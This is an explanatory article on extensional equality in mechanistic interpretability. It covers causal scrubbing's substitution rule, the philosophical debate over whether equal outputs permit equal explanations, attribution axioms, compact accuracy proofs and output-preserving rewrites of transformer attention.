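# Extensional equality in interpretability: replacing a model's function with one that gives the same outputs

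## Functions, computational graphs and the behaviour to be explained

Two functions are extensionally equal when they give the same output on every input in a stated domain. The term comes from logic and the foundations of mathematics, but it is also useful in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a neural network to work out how the network arrives at its outputs. Researchers usually rewrite a network before explaining it, for example by splitting one sum into several terms or treating a dozen components as one. Because the rewriting leaves every output unchanged, they take their explanation of the rewritten version to hold for the original network too.

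*Causal Scrubbing*, a series of posts published in December 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made the practice an explicit rule. The posts introduced a method for testing explanations of neural networks. Stating the rule exactly requires a few definitions, starting with what it means for two functions to be the same.

### Extension and intension

Take the formulas 2(x + 1) and 2x + 2. The first adds one and then doubles. The second doubles and then adds two.

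| x | 2(x + 1): after the first step | 2(x + 1): output | 2x + 2: after the first step | 2x + 2: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 10 | 11 | 22 | 20 | 22 |

The output columns match in every row, and by the distributive law they would match for any other number, but the intermediate columns differ. Whether this is one function or two depends on what "function" means. In *The Calculi of Lambda-Conversion*, the logician Church (1941) allowed for both answers by distinguishing functions in extension from functions in intension. Two functions in extension are the same if they accept the same range of arguments and give the same value for each argument. Two functions in intension can differ because their rules differ in meaning, even if the rules always yield the same result. The table of inputs and outputs is the extension of 2(x + 1), and the recipe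 "add one, then double" is its intension.

Church thought the idea of a difference in meaning between two rules was vague. A system of notation can make it exact in various ways, so there are many notions of a function in intension, some stricter than others. For example, 2(x + 1) and (x + 1)2 are different procedures under a strict notion but the same under a looser one. Sameness in extension has no such degrees, because once the range of arguments is settled, either every value matches or some value doesn't. It can still be hard to establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) points out that we cannot in general decide whether two rules are equal, even where they seem to behave alike.

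The same entry notes that philosophers of language often use "intensional" differently, for agreement across all possible worlds. Since arithmetic is the same in every possible world, 2(x + 1) and 2x + 2 would count as intensionally equal in that sense. Church's sense, in which an intension is a rule or procedure, is the one that matters for interpretability. Mathematics students now learn the extensional view as the definition of a function. According to *Practical Foundations of Mathematics*, Dirichlet proposed it only in 1829, and mathematicians thought it far too general to be useful until about 1870.

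Church's condition about the range of arguments matters because two functions can be extensionally equal on one set of inputs but not on a larger one. For example, x and |x| agree on every number from zero upwards but disagree at −1. A claim of extensional equality is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a domain, the set of inputs over which the equality is supposed to hold. For a neural network, the domain might be every possible input, the items in one dataset, or a single prompt.

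### Computational graphs

A computational graph represents a procedure. Its nodes are computations, and its edges show which results feed into which computations. The graph for 2(x + 1) runs from the input to an "add one" node, then to a "double" node, then to the output. The graph for 2x + 2 runs from the input to "double", then to "add two", then to the output. The two graphs differ but have the same extension, much as quicksort and mergesort return the same sorted list by different steps.

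A neural network is a computational graph too, though a very large one. Whoever draws the graph chooses how much to include in each node, which can be a single neuron, an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text), or several layers. A component's activation is the value it produces on a particular input. A rewrite is a change to the graph that doesn't change its input-output function.

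### Behaviour as an average

In causal scrubbing, Redwood Research starts from a dataset and a function f that assigns a number to each item in it. The behaviour to be explained is the average of f over the dataset, written E[f(x)], because "what the network does" is too vague a target.

The function f is usually larger than the network. Suppose the question is why a network M predicts well. Each item in the dataset then contains an input x and its correct label y, and

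f(x, y) = loss(M(x), y),

where the loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The network is one part of f and the loss is another. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the same work, stress that no part of the method distinguishes the "model" from the "metric". To the method they are all nodes in one graph.

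Extensional equality here means having the same loss on every item, because the extension of f is a table of losses. If the loss is squared error and the correct answer is 0, for example, a network that outputs 3 and a network that outputs −3 both have a loss of 9. Two networks whose outputs differ in this way on every item give the same f.

Much interpretability research fits this format, and the choice of dataset largely determines what is being explained. For example, language models tend to continue repeated pairs of tokens (words or fragments of words). If token A was followed by B earlier in a text, the model predicts B when A appears again. To study this, a researcher builds a dataset of prompts that contain AB and end in A, each with B as the expected completion, and asks why the model's loss on it is low. The attention heads that produce this pattern are called induction heads. They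 also seem to respond to tokens that are only similar to A, and Chan and colleagues note that the dataset determines whether this looser behaviour is part of what needs explaining. The quantity to be explained doesn't have to be a loss. Chan and colleagues read earlier work on curve detectors in a vision model as explaining a correlation between how strongly a neuron fires and how close a curve's orientation is to some reference angle.

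Chan and colleagues cite noise as their reason for explaining an average rather than the output on every input. If noise partly drives a network's outputs, anyone accounting for the full distribution has to explain where the noise comes from. Even a randomly initialised network, which has learned nothing, would then need a detailed explanation.

### The substitution rule

If f(x) = f′(x) on every input, Chan and colleagues (2022) "always consider it a valid move to suggest an alternative function", and to explain f′ in place of f.

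In practice f′ is usually the same network with its graph redrawn, for instance with one node copied or one activation split into a sum. The rule enters the method at its foundation, in the definition of what counts as an explanation. Redwood Research uses the word "hypothesis" for a triple (G, I, c):

- G is a computational graph that is extensionally equal to f over the whole domain.
- I is a second, usually much simpler graph, the proposed interpretation.
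- c is a map from the nodes of I to nodes of G. Different nodes of I go to different nodes of G, and wherever I has an edge, G has the corresponding edge. Input goes to input and output to output.

Under the substitution rule, G only has to compute the same values as f. It need not be the graph that the network's own code follows. If a network computed 2(x + 1), a researcher could take the graph of 2x + 2 as G and attach an interpretation to the node that computes 2x.

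The map c only matches nodes of I to nodes of G. It does not specify how to convert a value in I, such as True, into an activation. Under the hypothesis, nodes of G that c leaves out are unimportant for the behaviour. The interpretation may be an imperfect rule of thumb that sometimes disagrees with the correct label, in which case the hypothesis implies that the network gets those items wrong.

### Testing a hypothesis by swapping activations

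Redwood Research illustrates the test with a toy model. Each input is three numbers and a True or False label. In G, nodes A, B and C process the numbers, node D combines their results, and a final node compares D with the label and returns the loss. The interpretation I has a node A′ that checks whether the first number is greater than 3, a node B′ that does the same for the second number, and a node D′ that takes the OR of the two. The map c pairs A′ with A, B′ with B and D′ with D. The interpretation has no node corresponding to C and does not use the third number.

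If this account of the model is right, some activations should be interchangeable. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both have the label True, and the first number exceeds 3 in each, so A′ is True on both. Replacing A's activation during a run on (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4) should therefore preserve the behaviour. The same swap is allowed at D, since D′ is also True on both inputs. It is not allowed at B, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 isn't.

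The swap at A could show that the hypothesis is wrong. If A encodes the size of the first number and D uses that size, then replacing the activation for 5 with the activation for 8 will change D's output and probably the loss.

Parts that are supposed not to matter can be replaced more freely. C is one such part, so its activation on (5, 6, 7) can be replaced with its activation on any item in the dataset, such as (1, 2, 9), where both checks fail. Likewise, the second and third numbers going into A can come from an unrelated item, provided that the first number stays suitable. These replacements are easier to track if G is unfolded into a tree in which every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. Replacing an activation then means replacing all the copies of the input upstream of it.

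The causal scrubbing algorithm makes as many such replacements as the hypothesis allows, all in the same run. It works backwards from the output. With made-up data, one run could go like this:

1. Draw a reference item at random, say (5, 6, 7) with label True. The label stays in place for the final comparison.
2. The final node needs a value from D. D′ is True on the reference item, so draw at random from the items on which D′ is True. Say the draw gives (1, 9, 2).
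3. D needs values from A, B and C. On (1, 9, 2), A′ is False and B′ is True. For A, draw an item on which A′ is False, such as (2, 7, 7). For B, make a separate draw among the items on which B′ is True, such as (8, 5, 0). For C, draw anything.
4. A keeps its important input, the 2, and takes its second and third numbers from another random item. B keeps the 5 and takes its first and third numbers from yet another.
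5. Compute A, B, C and D from these mixed inputs, compare D with the label True, and record the loss.

Repeating this many times and averaging the losses gives the scrubbed expectation, E_scrubbed. In the run above, none of the numbers 5, 6 and 7 had to reach the output. The run preserved only the reference item's label and the fact that at least one of its first two numbers exceeded 3. If the hypothesis is right that the model needs nothing else, E_scrubbed should be close to E[f(x)].

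A comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a later post about using the method, describes the procedure as computing the aggressive prediction that all these swaps together won't change the average output. This prediction is weaker than the full hypothesis. It concerns which inputs are interchangeable at a node, and Redwood Research says that passing the test does not rule out every incorrect hypothesis.

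Older ablation tests usually set a supposedly irrelevant activation to zero or to its average over the dataset. Redwood Research prefers resampling ablation, which replaces the activation with its value on another input. The reason is that an activation should count as irrelevant if it carries no useful information about the current input, even if a later component relies on it staying within its usual range. Resampling keeps the usual range of values and breaks only their connection with the particular input. Zeroing can put the network into a state it never otherwise enters, in which case the results partly reflect behaviour the network doesn't normally show.

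In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) develop the idea of pairing a simple graph with a complicated one into a general theory for mechanistic interpretability. They treat causal scrubbing as one of several methods within it.

### Loss recovered

A scrubbed loss of 0.4 means little on its own. To put it on a scale, Chan and colleagues use two reference points: the loss of the intact model, E_model, and the loss after shuffling the correct labels among the model's outputs, E_randomized. Then

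% loss recovered = 100 × (E_scrubbed − E_randomized) / (E_model − E_randomized).

If the intact model has a loss of 0.2, the shuffled version 1.2 and the scrubbed version 0.4, the result is 100 × (−0.8) / (−1.0), or 80%. The shuffled version, which scores 0%, corresponds to the hypothesis that the model's inputs and outputs are unrelated. This baseline is lenient because a model with shuffled labels makes confident guesses about the wrong items, so it does worse than someone who knows nothing and guesses with suitable caution. The figure can also fall below zero, or exceed 100% if scrubbing lowers the loss, and the authors advise against reading it as a literal fraction.

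Redwood Research tried the measure on a small transformer (the standard architecture of language models) that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The main claim was that three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the string opens correctly and has equal numbers of each parenthesis, and the third checks that the nesting depth never goes negative. Adding a claim about how the first two heads work gave 88% of the loss recovered. Adding a claim about the third head instead gave 84%, and all the claims together gave 72%. This drop is expected because a more specific hypothesis allows more swaps, and the combined version mixed up to 51 different inputs in a single run. For induction heads in a two-layer language model, the textbook account recovered only 35%. The researchers reached 86% after several amendments, one of which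 let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one.

It is less clear how far these percentages can be relied on. Buck Shlegeris, one of the authors, wrote in a later review that the metric was still the most reasonable one available "by a pretty large margin", and that few people had built on the work, partly because it makes explanations look bad. A few months after publication, one of the researchers commented that their biggest regret was having thought they knew how to interpret the numbers, when in fact they were "pretty confused about this".

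## The argument that equal outputs permit substitution

Redwood Research presents the substitution rule as a move that is always valid. Written out, the argument behind it has five steps:

1. The target is a quantity Q(f), such as the average of f over a dataset D.
2. Q depends only on the outputs of f on D.
3. f′ has the same outputs as f on D.
4. So Q(f′) = Q(f).
5. So an explanation of Q(f′) is also an explanation of Q(f).

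The first four steps are plain mathematics. If f gives losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 on three items, the average is 0.3, and any other function with those three losses has the same average, however it arrives at them. The conclusion Q(f′) = Q(f) can fail only if Q depends on more than outputs. Running time is one example, since quicksort and mergesort can need different numbers of comparisons for the same list. Another is the loss after deleting an attention head, because two networks with the same outputs can have different heads.

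Step 5 introduces the word "explanation", which does not appear in the mathematics. Someone can accept that Q(f′) and Q(f) are the same number and still doubt that the same explanation applies to both functions. Nearly all disagreement about the substitution rule concerns this last step.

### Equality of functions in proof systems

Step 4 relies on the substitution of equals, the rule that if a and b are the same thing, whatever is true of a is true of b. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* gives Leibniz's Law and the substitutivity of identicals as the usual names for this rule. Applying it to functions also requires function extensionality, because step 3 only gives a separate equality f(x) = f′(x) for each input x. Function extensionality lets us conclude from all of these that f = f′.

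Function extensionality can be proved in some proof systems but not others. It is a theorem in Lean, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. The proof uses quotients, a construction that groups related objects and treats each group as one object. Here, two functions belong to the same group if they agree on every input. All the functions in a group give the same output at any input x, so the group determines a function that gives that output at x. If f and f′ are in the same group, this function is equal to both of them, so f = f′.

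Any statement in Lean that is true of f as a function is then also true of f′. To prove that one sorting procedure takes fewer steps than another, a user has to define procedures as objects that include their steps and state the theorem about those objects. Lean also has an axiom, propositional extensionality, which makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, so users can substitute one for the other wherever it occurs.

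Intensional type theory, a foundation for constructive mathematics originating with the logician Per Martin-Löf, is stricter. Sestini (2023), in *Bootstrapping extensionality*, notes that it has convenient computational properties but, as traditionally defined, lacks function extensionality. Logicians show that the principle is unprovable there by building models in which all the theory's rules hold but the principle fails. Cavallo and Höfer (2026), in *Univalence without function extensionality*, list several such models, the earliest from 1993. *The next 700 syntactical models of type theory* attributes the gap to the theory's rules for functions, which leave part of what a function is unspecified. For example, a model can give every function a hidden label, so that two functions with the same outputs but different labels count as different while the basic rules still hold.

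None of this affects step 4 when Q is an average over a finite dataset. The average is a sum of numbers divided by a count, so one can replace f(x) with f′(x) in each term without assuming that f and f′ are the same function. Function extensionality is necessary only for claims about arbitrary properties of f. Even in Lean, it doesn't make the computational graphs of f and f′ equal. The graphs are different objects, so transferring a claim from one to the other requires a separate argument.

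### Swapping equivalents after "because"

Substitution seems to fail in some ordinary sentences. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly, and Superman is Clark Kent, but it is natural to deny that she believes Clark Kent can fly. Substitution may also fail in explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) calls a concept hyperintensional if replacing one statement with another that is true in exactly the same possible circumstances can turn a truth into a falsehood. For example, "The proposition that snow is white is true because snow is white" sounds right, but swapping its two halves makes it sound wrong, although neither half could be true without the other.

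Neural networks are an extreme case because, once the weights and dataset are fixed, "the average of f is 0.3" is a mathematical truth, and so is every fact about activations that a researcher might cite to explain it. On the standard view, mathematical truths hold in all possible circumstances, so they are all necessarily equivalent. If "because" let us swap necessary equivalents, any arithmetical truth, such as 2 + 2 = 4, would explain the network's loss just as well as a description of its attention heads does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about mathematics in general, where one truth can explain another without every truth explaining every other. So anyone who thinks that only some accounts of a network explain its loss is already treating explanation as hyperintensional. In that case, the equality of Q(f′) and Q(f) isn't enough to establish step 5.

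The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks that intuitions of this kind are unreliable. He argues that people judge "A because B" by asking whether B would be a good reply to "Why A?", which depends on what the listener already knows. For example, people tend to accept "Vera is a vixen because Vera is a female fox" and reject the reverse, yet "vixen" and "female fox" are synonyms, so the two sentences can't differ in what they claim. He attributes the preference to which term is more familiar. If he is right, a preference for one explanation of a network over another might also reflect the audience rather than the network. Critics have argued that Williamson gets the psychology wrong, though most of the replies the encyclopedia lists concern his treatment of "if" rather than "because".

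Step 5 remains doubtful even if Williamson is right. In his example, "vixen" and "female fox" describe the same animal, but the computational graphs of 2(x + 1) and 2x + 2 have different intermediate values. A researcher can identify that difference without relying on intuitions about whether a sentence with "because" sounds right.

Step 5 is sound on one reading of "explanation". Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a scientific explanation as an answer to a why-question, and a good one as showing that the phenomenon was to be expected. Suppose that showing this means deriving the phenomenon. Then a derivation of Q(f′) = 0.3, combined with a proof that f and f′ agree on D, is a derivation of Q(f) = 0.3. The explanation of f contains the explanation of f′ and the proof of agreement, and its quality depends on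 both.

It is easy to prove that the rewrites researchers mostly use give the same outputs as the original. Splitting a sum into its terms, for example, takes one line of algebra, which holds for any network weights. In a comment under the main causal scrubbing post, a member of the Redwood Research team accepts any decomposition of the model into a graph "that we can prove is extensionally equal". The comment sets no limit on what the proof may involve, and for some rewrites the proof is where all the difficulty lies.

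### The lookup table and the constant zero function

Redwood Research points out two rewrites that satisfy the rule but explain nothing. One replaces f with a lookup table, made for example by running f on all 10,000 items of a dataset and storing the 10,000 losses. The table is extensionally equal to f on that dataset, and it gives a true account of the average loss by listing the losses and taking their mean. But the proof that the table agrees with f consists of running f on every item, so anyone who has measured the loss already has everything in the table.

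The other rewrite applies to a model that performs perfectly. If the loss is exactly zero on every item, f is extensionally equal to the function that returns 0 without using its input, and the average of that function is trivial to explain. But proving that the two functions are equal requires showing that the model gets every item right, which is the fact that needed explaining. The case is also rarer than it sounds, because even a very small loss rules it out. Redwood Research's parenthesis classifier had a loss of 0.0003, so the constant zero function couldn't replace f there.

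Where the constant zero function is available as a substitute, it gets a perfect score from causal scrubbing. If it is used as the graph G and the hypothesis is that nothing about the input matters, every swap is permissible, so the output stays at 0 and the loss recovered is 100%. The same hypothesis about the network's ordinary graph would score 0%.

A preference for short explanations would exclude the lookup table but not the constant zero function. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, arguing that a good explanation uses regularities in the data to describe it more briefly. The lookup table compresses nothing, while the constant zero function compresses the losses about as far as anything could. They add that compression isn't sufficient for understanding, since a zip file doesn't generally give more understanding than the file it came from. The constant zero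 function illustrates the same point.

Redwood Research replies that causal scrubbing is meant to check whether a given interpretation is faithful, not to generate mechanistic interpretations or ensure that people submit only mechanistic ones. This is reasonable when a person proposes the interpretations, because someone who wants to know how a network matches parentheses won't submit a table of its losses.

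The reply is weaker for some of the uses Redwood Research had in mind. In the main post, the team hoped to specify a space of hypotheses and let an optimisation algorithm find the most predictive ones. If that space included every extensionally equal rewrite, the search could return a lookup table or the constant zero function, since both score 100%. Avoiding this would require restricting rewrites or rewarding more specific explanations. The team wrote that it didn't know how to encourage specific explanations, and had only a tentative idea about giving each hypothesis a budget.

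Redwood Research defines faithfulness as how accurately a hypothesis corresponds to the "real reasons" behind the model's behaviour, and offers the scrubbed loss as a reasonable proxy for it. But a table of losses passes this test even though it isn't the reason the network's loss is low. The team had hoped to check interpretations the way Lean checks proofs, but concluded that this doesn't work because there is probably no efficient procedure that rejects every false explanation. A passing score is therefore evidence about f′, the rewritten function. To treat it as evidence about how the network works, a researcher needs separate grounds for thinking that the rewrite preserved the steps in question.

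### Attribution methods

Some research is concerned only with outputs, and there the substitution rule is much less controversial. Attribution methods are an older example. They divide the credit for a prediction among the input features, such as the pixels of an image. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposes an axiom, implementation invariance, which requires that two networks that are extensionally equal on all possible inputs receive identical attributions. The axiom in effect imposes step 2 of the argument as a requirement on Q.

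Some well-known methods violated the axiom. The following pair of small networks shows how, where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

f′(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The functions f and f′ agree on every input. Both return 1 on the input (3, 1) and 0 on the baseline (0, 0), which stands for the absence of a signal. The method DeepLift passes credit backwards through the network in proportion to how much each part changed from the baseline. In f, the quantity inside the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises from 0 to 1, so each unit of change receives half a unit of credit. This gives x₁ a score of 1.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5. In f′, the quantity inside the outer ReLU rises from 0 to 1, as does the output, so each unit of change receives a full unit of credit and the scores are 2 and −1.

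Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients instead. For each feature, the method averages the gradient (the rate at which the output changes with that feature) along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies the average by the feature's change from baseline to input. Gradients depend only on the function, so f and f′ both get 1.5 and −0.5. The axiom requires equality on all inputs, not just on D, because most points on the line lie outside any dataset.

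They justify the axiom by arguing that assigning credit for an output to the input features makes no reference to implementation. A network often has more parameters than it needs, so two training runs can reach different weights that compute the same function, and they find it undesirable for attributions to differ for that reason. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) restates the concern that, without the axiom, attributions may carry information about implementation details such as architecture. That information would get in the way of a doctor who wants to know which pixels led to a diagnosis, but it is what someone studying mechanisms wants to learn, and a method that satisfies the axiom discards it by design.

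Even for questions about inputs and outputs, the axiom doesn't determine which attribution is correct. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller value. The Shapley-Shubik method, from economics, switches the features on in every possible order and averages the results, which gives each feature half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

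### Proofs of a model's accuracy

Proofs of a model's accuracy are also only about its outputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used interpretations of small networks to write such proofs. They trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention head, to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%. Each proof consists of a computation that takes a model's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A mistaken interpretation can therefore weaken the guarantee but can't make it false, whereas causal scrubbing has no comparable protection.

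The simplest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ possible sequences, about 16.8 million. Like the lookup table, this proof is valid but long. Shorter proofs need facts about how the model works. Gross and colleagues found that the models attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in value, and copy whatever they attend to, while the order of the numbers hardly matters. Using the structure of the network, they showed that a model must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences with at most three distinct numbers, which leaves far fewer cases to check. Shorter proofs still assume the worst case for each part of the calculation separately, even where those worst cases can't occur together.

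| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Assume the worst about parts separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the "mean+diff" rewrite | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The rewrite that separates the last two rows changes no output. Suppose a total is the sum of two parts, where y and z can each be 0 or 1. The first part is 0 when y = 0 and 10 when y = 1. The second part is 10 + z when y = 0 and z when y = 1. The total is never below 10, but each part has a minimum of 0, so adding the separate minimums gives a lower bound of only 0. Moving the second part's average over z, which is 10.5 or 0.5 depending on y, into the first part makes the first part 10.5 in both cases and the second z − 0.5. Their minimums are 10.5 and −0.5, which add up to 10, the true minimum.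 So extensionally equal forms of a calculation can differ greatly in how strong a bound a short proof can establish, even when only the outputs matter.

The counterpart of step 5 is uncontroversial here. A proof about f′, together with a proof that f and f′ agree, is a proof about f, whatever one thinks about "because". The two functions don't have to be equal. If f′ is never more accurate than f, a guaranteed minimum accuracy for f′ also holds for f. The shorter proofs use this to handle the parts of the model that the interpretation leaves out.

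These proofs can also distinguish the lookup table from a real interpretation, since the table produces only the longest proof. Gross and colleagues report that proofs drawing on more understanding of the model tended to be shorter. Among proofs that used the same simplified description of the attention pattern, the guarantee tended to be tighter for models that the description fitted better. But when the researchers approximated several matrices separately and assumed the worst about how the small errors combined, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. The models they studied had only one layer, and this problem is a serious obstacle for networks with many layers.

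*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to grade mechanistic explanations for accuracy and simplicity, and cites further work on such proofs by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). It also argues that a nontrivial guarantee generally requires a mechanistic explanation. This holds only where the proof has to be short, because a brute-force proof can give a guarantee without one. Gross and colleagues go further and describe their work as formally proving that a transformer "implements an algorithm". But their theorems bound only its accuracy, and a network that found the largest number by quite different steps could satisfy the same bound.

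## Exact rewrites used to interpret neural networks

A rewrite is useful because it changes which activations a researcher can swap independently, and therefore which claims an experiment can test. Redwood Research lists several rewrites that work on any computational graph. Other rewrites depend on how transformers are built.

### Copying, merging and splitting nodes

Suppose a node computes u = g(x) and two later nodes use the result, so that the output is h₁(u) + h₂(u). Copying the node gives

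h₁(u₁) + h₂(u₂), where u₁ = g(x) and u₂ = g(x).

Suppose a node u feeds both h₁ and h₂. Giving each its own copy of u, called u₁ and u₂, leaves the output unchanged as long as both copies receive the same input. The copies let a researcher test the claim that h₁ and h₂ use different information from u. For example, if the input x is a text, h₁ might depend only on its first word and h₂ only on its length. Then u₁ can be computed from any text with the same first word as x, and u₂ from any text of the same length. Without the copies, a single replacement text would have to match x in both first word and length.

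Merging is useful when several components compute the same feature. Suppose two attention heads, with outputs a and b, both encode whether a string of parentheses starts with an open one. A researcher can treat the pair (a, b) as the output of a single node and take both values from the same replacement string. Keeping the heads separate, with two copies of the feature in the interpretation, tests a stronger claim because a and b can come from different strings. If both heads also encode the string's length, and a later component compares the two lengths, replacing the outputs separately will disrupt the network, but replacing them together won't.

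Sometimes a researcher thinks that a feature occupies only part of an activation, such as one direction or a subspace spanned by several directions. If P is the projection onto that subspace, then

a = Pa + (a − Pa).

For example, the activation (3, 4) can be written as (3, 0) + (0, 4). To test the claim that the first axis contains everything relevant, a researcher keeps (3, 0) and replaces (0, 4) with the corresponding term from another input. If the claim is about the diagonal instead, the activation splits into (3.5, 3.5) + (−0.5, 0.5).

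The last of the general rewrites starts from a formula φ that predicts a component's activation from the input:

a(x) = φ(x) + (a(x) − φ(x)).

The second term is the residual, the amount by which the prediction is wrong. If φ predicts 10 and the true activation is 10.2, the residual is 0.2. The researcher keeps the 10 and replaces the 0.2 with the residual from another input. If that residual is −0.1, the later components receive 9.9. Redwood Research finds this especially useful for testing claims about quantities that vary continuously.

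This equation holds for any φ, however bad. If φ is always 0, the residual is the whole activation, and resampling it removes all the information about the input. So proving extensional equality doesn't support φ, and the evidence has to come from the experiment. If φ is a bad formula, the residual contains important information, and resampling it raises the loss. Trained replacements for whole layers can use the same identity, with a learned function as φ.

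### A transformer as a sum of paths

A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that the residual stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the earlier layers.

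The output of an attention layer is itself a sum with one term per head. This isn't obvious from the usual formula, which stacks the heads' results r₁, r₂ and so on into one long vector and multiplies it by a matrix W_O. Cutting the matrix into one block per head gives

W_O [r₁; r₂; …] = W_O¹r₁ + W_O²r₂ + …

Programmers prefer to stack the attention heads' outputs because computers handle one large multiplication efficiently. Elhage and colleagues prefer to write the result as a sum over heads, which lets them study each head separately. Redwood Research used this sum to reduce its parenthesis classifier to a graph with only five computations. Three heads thought to matter each had their own node, and a single node contained all the other terms.

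A similar simplification works inside a head. When a head decides how much the token with vector x should draw on an earlier token with vector y, it computes a query W_Qx and a key W_Ky. Their dot product is the score:

score = (W_Qx) · (W_Ky) = xᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)y.

The softmax function turns the scores for the available tokens into attention weights that add up to one. The head then computes a value W_Vy for each token, averages the values using these weights, and multiplies the result by W_O. So the four matrices affect the output only through two products. The query-key matrix W_QᵀW_K determines which tokens the head draws on, and the output-value matrix W_OW_V determines what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues note that running a model with these combined matrices would be very inefficient, but this form is easier to analyse because it doesn't need separate queries, keys and values.

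With one attention layer and no other kind of layer, a whole model can be multiplied out. Let W_E be the matrix that turns tokens into embeddings and W_U the matrix that turns the final vector into scores for the next token. The scores are then

W_UW_E (current token) + Σ over heads and earlier positions of attention weight × W_UW_OW_VW_E (token at that position).

The first term can only capture which words tend to follow the current word, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each of the other terms involves an earlier token, the current token, and a candidate for the next token. Elhage and colleagues read these patterns from the multiplied matrices. They found that 10 of the 12 heads in one model were mostly copying earlier tokens, according to a summary measure they consider imperfect.

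The expanded form also explains some of the model's mistakes. If one head raises the probability of both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", it also raises the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". This happens because one matrix determines how strongly the head attends from "in" or "at" to "keep", while a separate matrix determines which words "keep" makes more likely. Elhage and colleagues frequently saw errors of this sort.

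Even so, the expanded form of this small model is hard to take in. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each product matrix has around 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to understanding a giant linear regression, where the method isn't mysterious but there are too many numbers to keep in mind.

### Rescaling queries and keys

An attention head's score depends on its query and key matrices only through their product, and many pairs of matrices have the same product. The simplest case is a head whose queries and keys are single numbers.

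| Version | Query | Key | Score | With x = 1 and y = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2x | 3y | 6xy | query 2, key 6, score 12 |
| Second | 6x | y | 6xy | query 6, key 2, score 12 |

The two versions give the same score for every x and y, so the head attends to the same tokens and produces the same output. But with these inputs, the key is three times the query in the first version and a third of it in the second. A claim about the size of the keys therefore applies to only one version, unlike a claim about the score.

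*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) states the general version. For any invertible matrix Λ, replacing W_Q with ΛW_Q and W_K with Λ⁻ᵀW_K, where Λ⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of Λ, leaves W_QᵀW_K unchanged. In two or more dimensions, this can also change angles. For example, one choice of Λ turns the perpendicular keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. It also turns each query (a, b) into (a, b − a), so the query's scores with the two keys are still a and b.

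Some published explanations rely on quantities that can change while the model's outputs stay the same. Yao and colleagues discuss KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored tokens according to the angles between their keys. They don't dispute that it works well, but the function a model computes doesn't determine these angles, so two models with identical outputs could discard different tokens.

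An attention head's value and output matrices can also be rewritten without changing the head's output. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) shows that for any invertible S, replacing W_V with S⁻¹W_V and W_O with W_OS leaves their product unchanged. Reordering the heads doesn't change the layer's output either, because the layer sums the heads' contributions and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

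Models that use rotary position embedding allow less freedom, because they rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position in the text, and a rewrite has to be compatible with these rotations. *GaugeQuant* (2026) finds that a rewrite can then rotate queries and keys only within separate two-dimensional planes, each independently, while the values keep all of their freedom. According to *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), each plane can also be rescaled, and in models that apply the position rotation to only some of the coordinates, the other coordinates keep their full freedom. Because different planes can be rescaled by different amounts, a rewrite can still change the lengths of vectors and the angles between them.

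Rescaling can also affect measurements that don't use queries or keys directly, such as the gradient of the loss with respect to a head's weights, which researchers often use to judge how important the head is. In the one-dimensional example, the score is (query weight) × (key weight) × xy. In the first version, the score changes by 3xy per unit change in the query weight and by 2xy per unit change in the key weight. In the second version, these rates are xy and 6xy. Integrated gradients avoids the problem because it uses gradients with respect to the inputs, which don't change.

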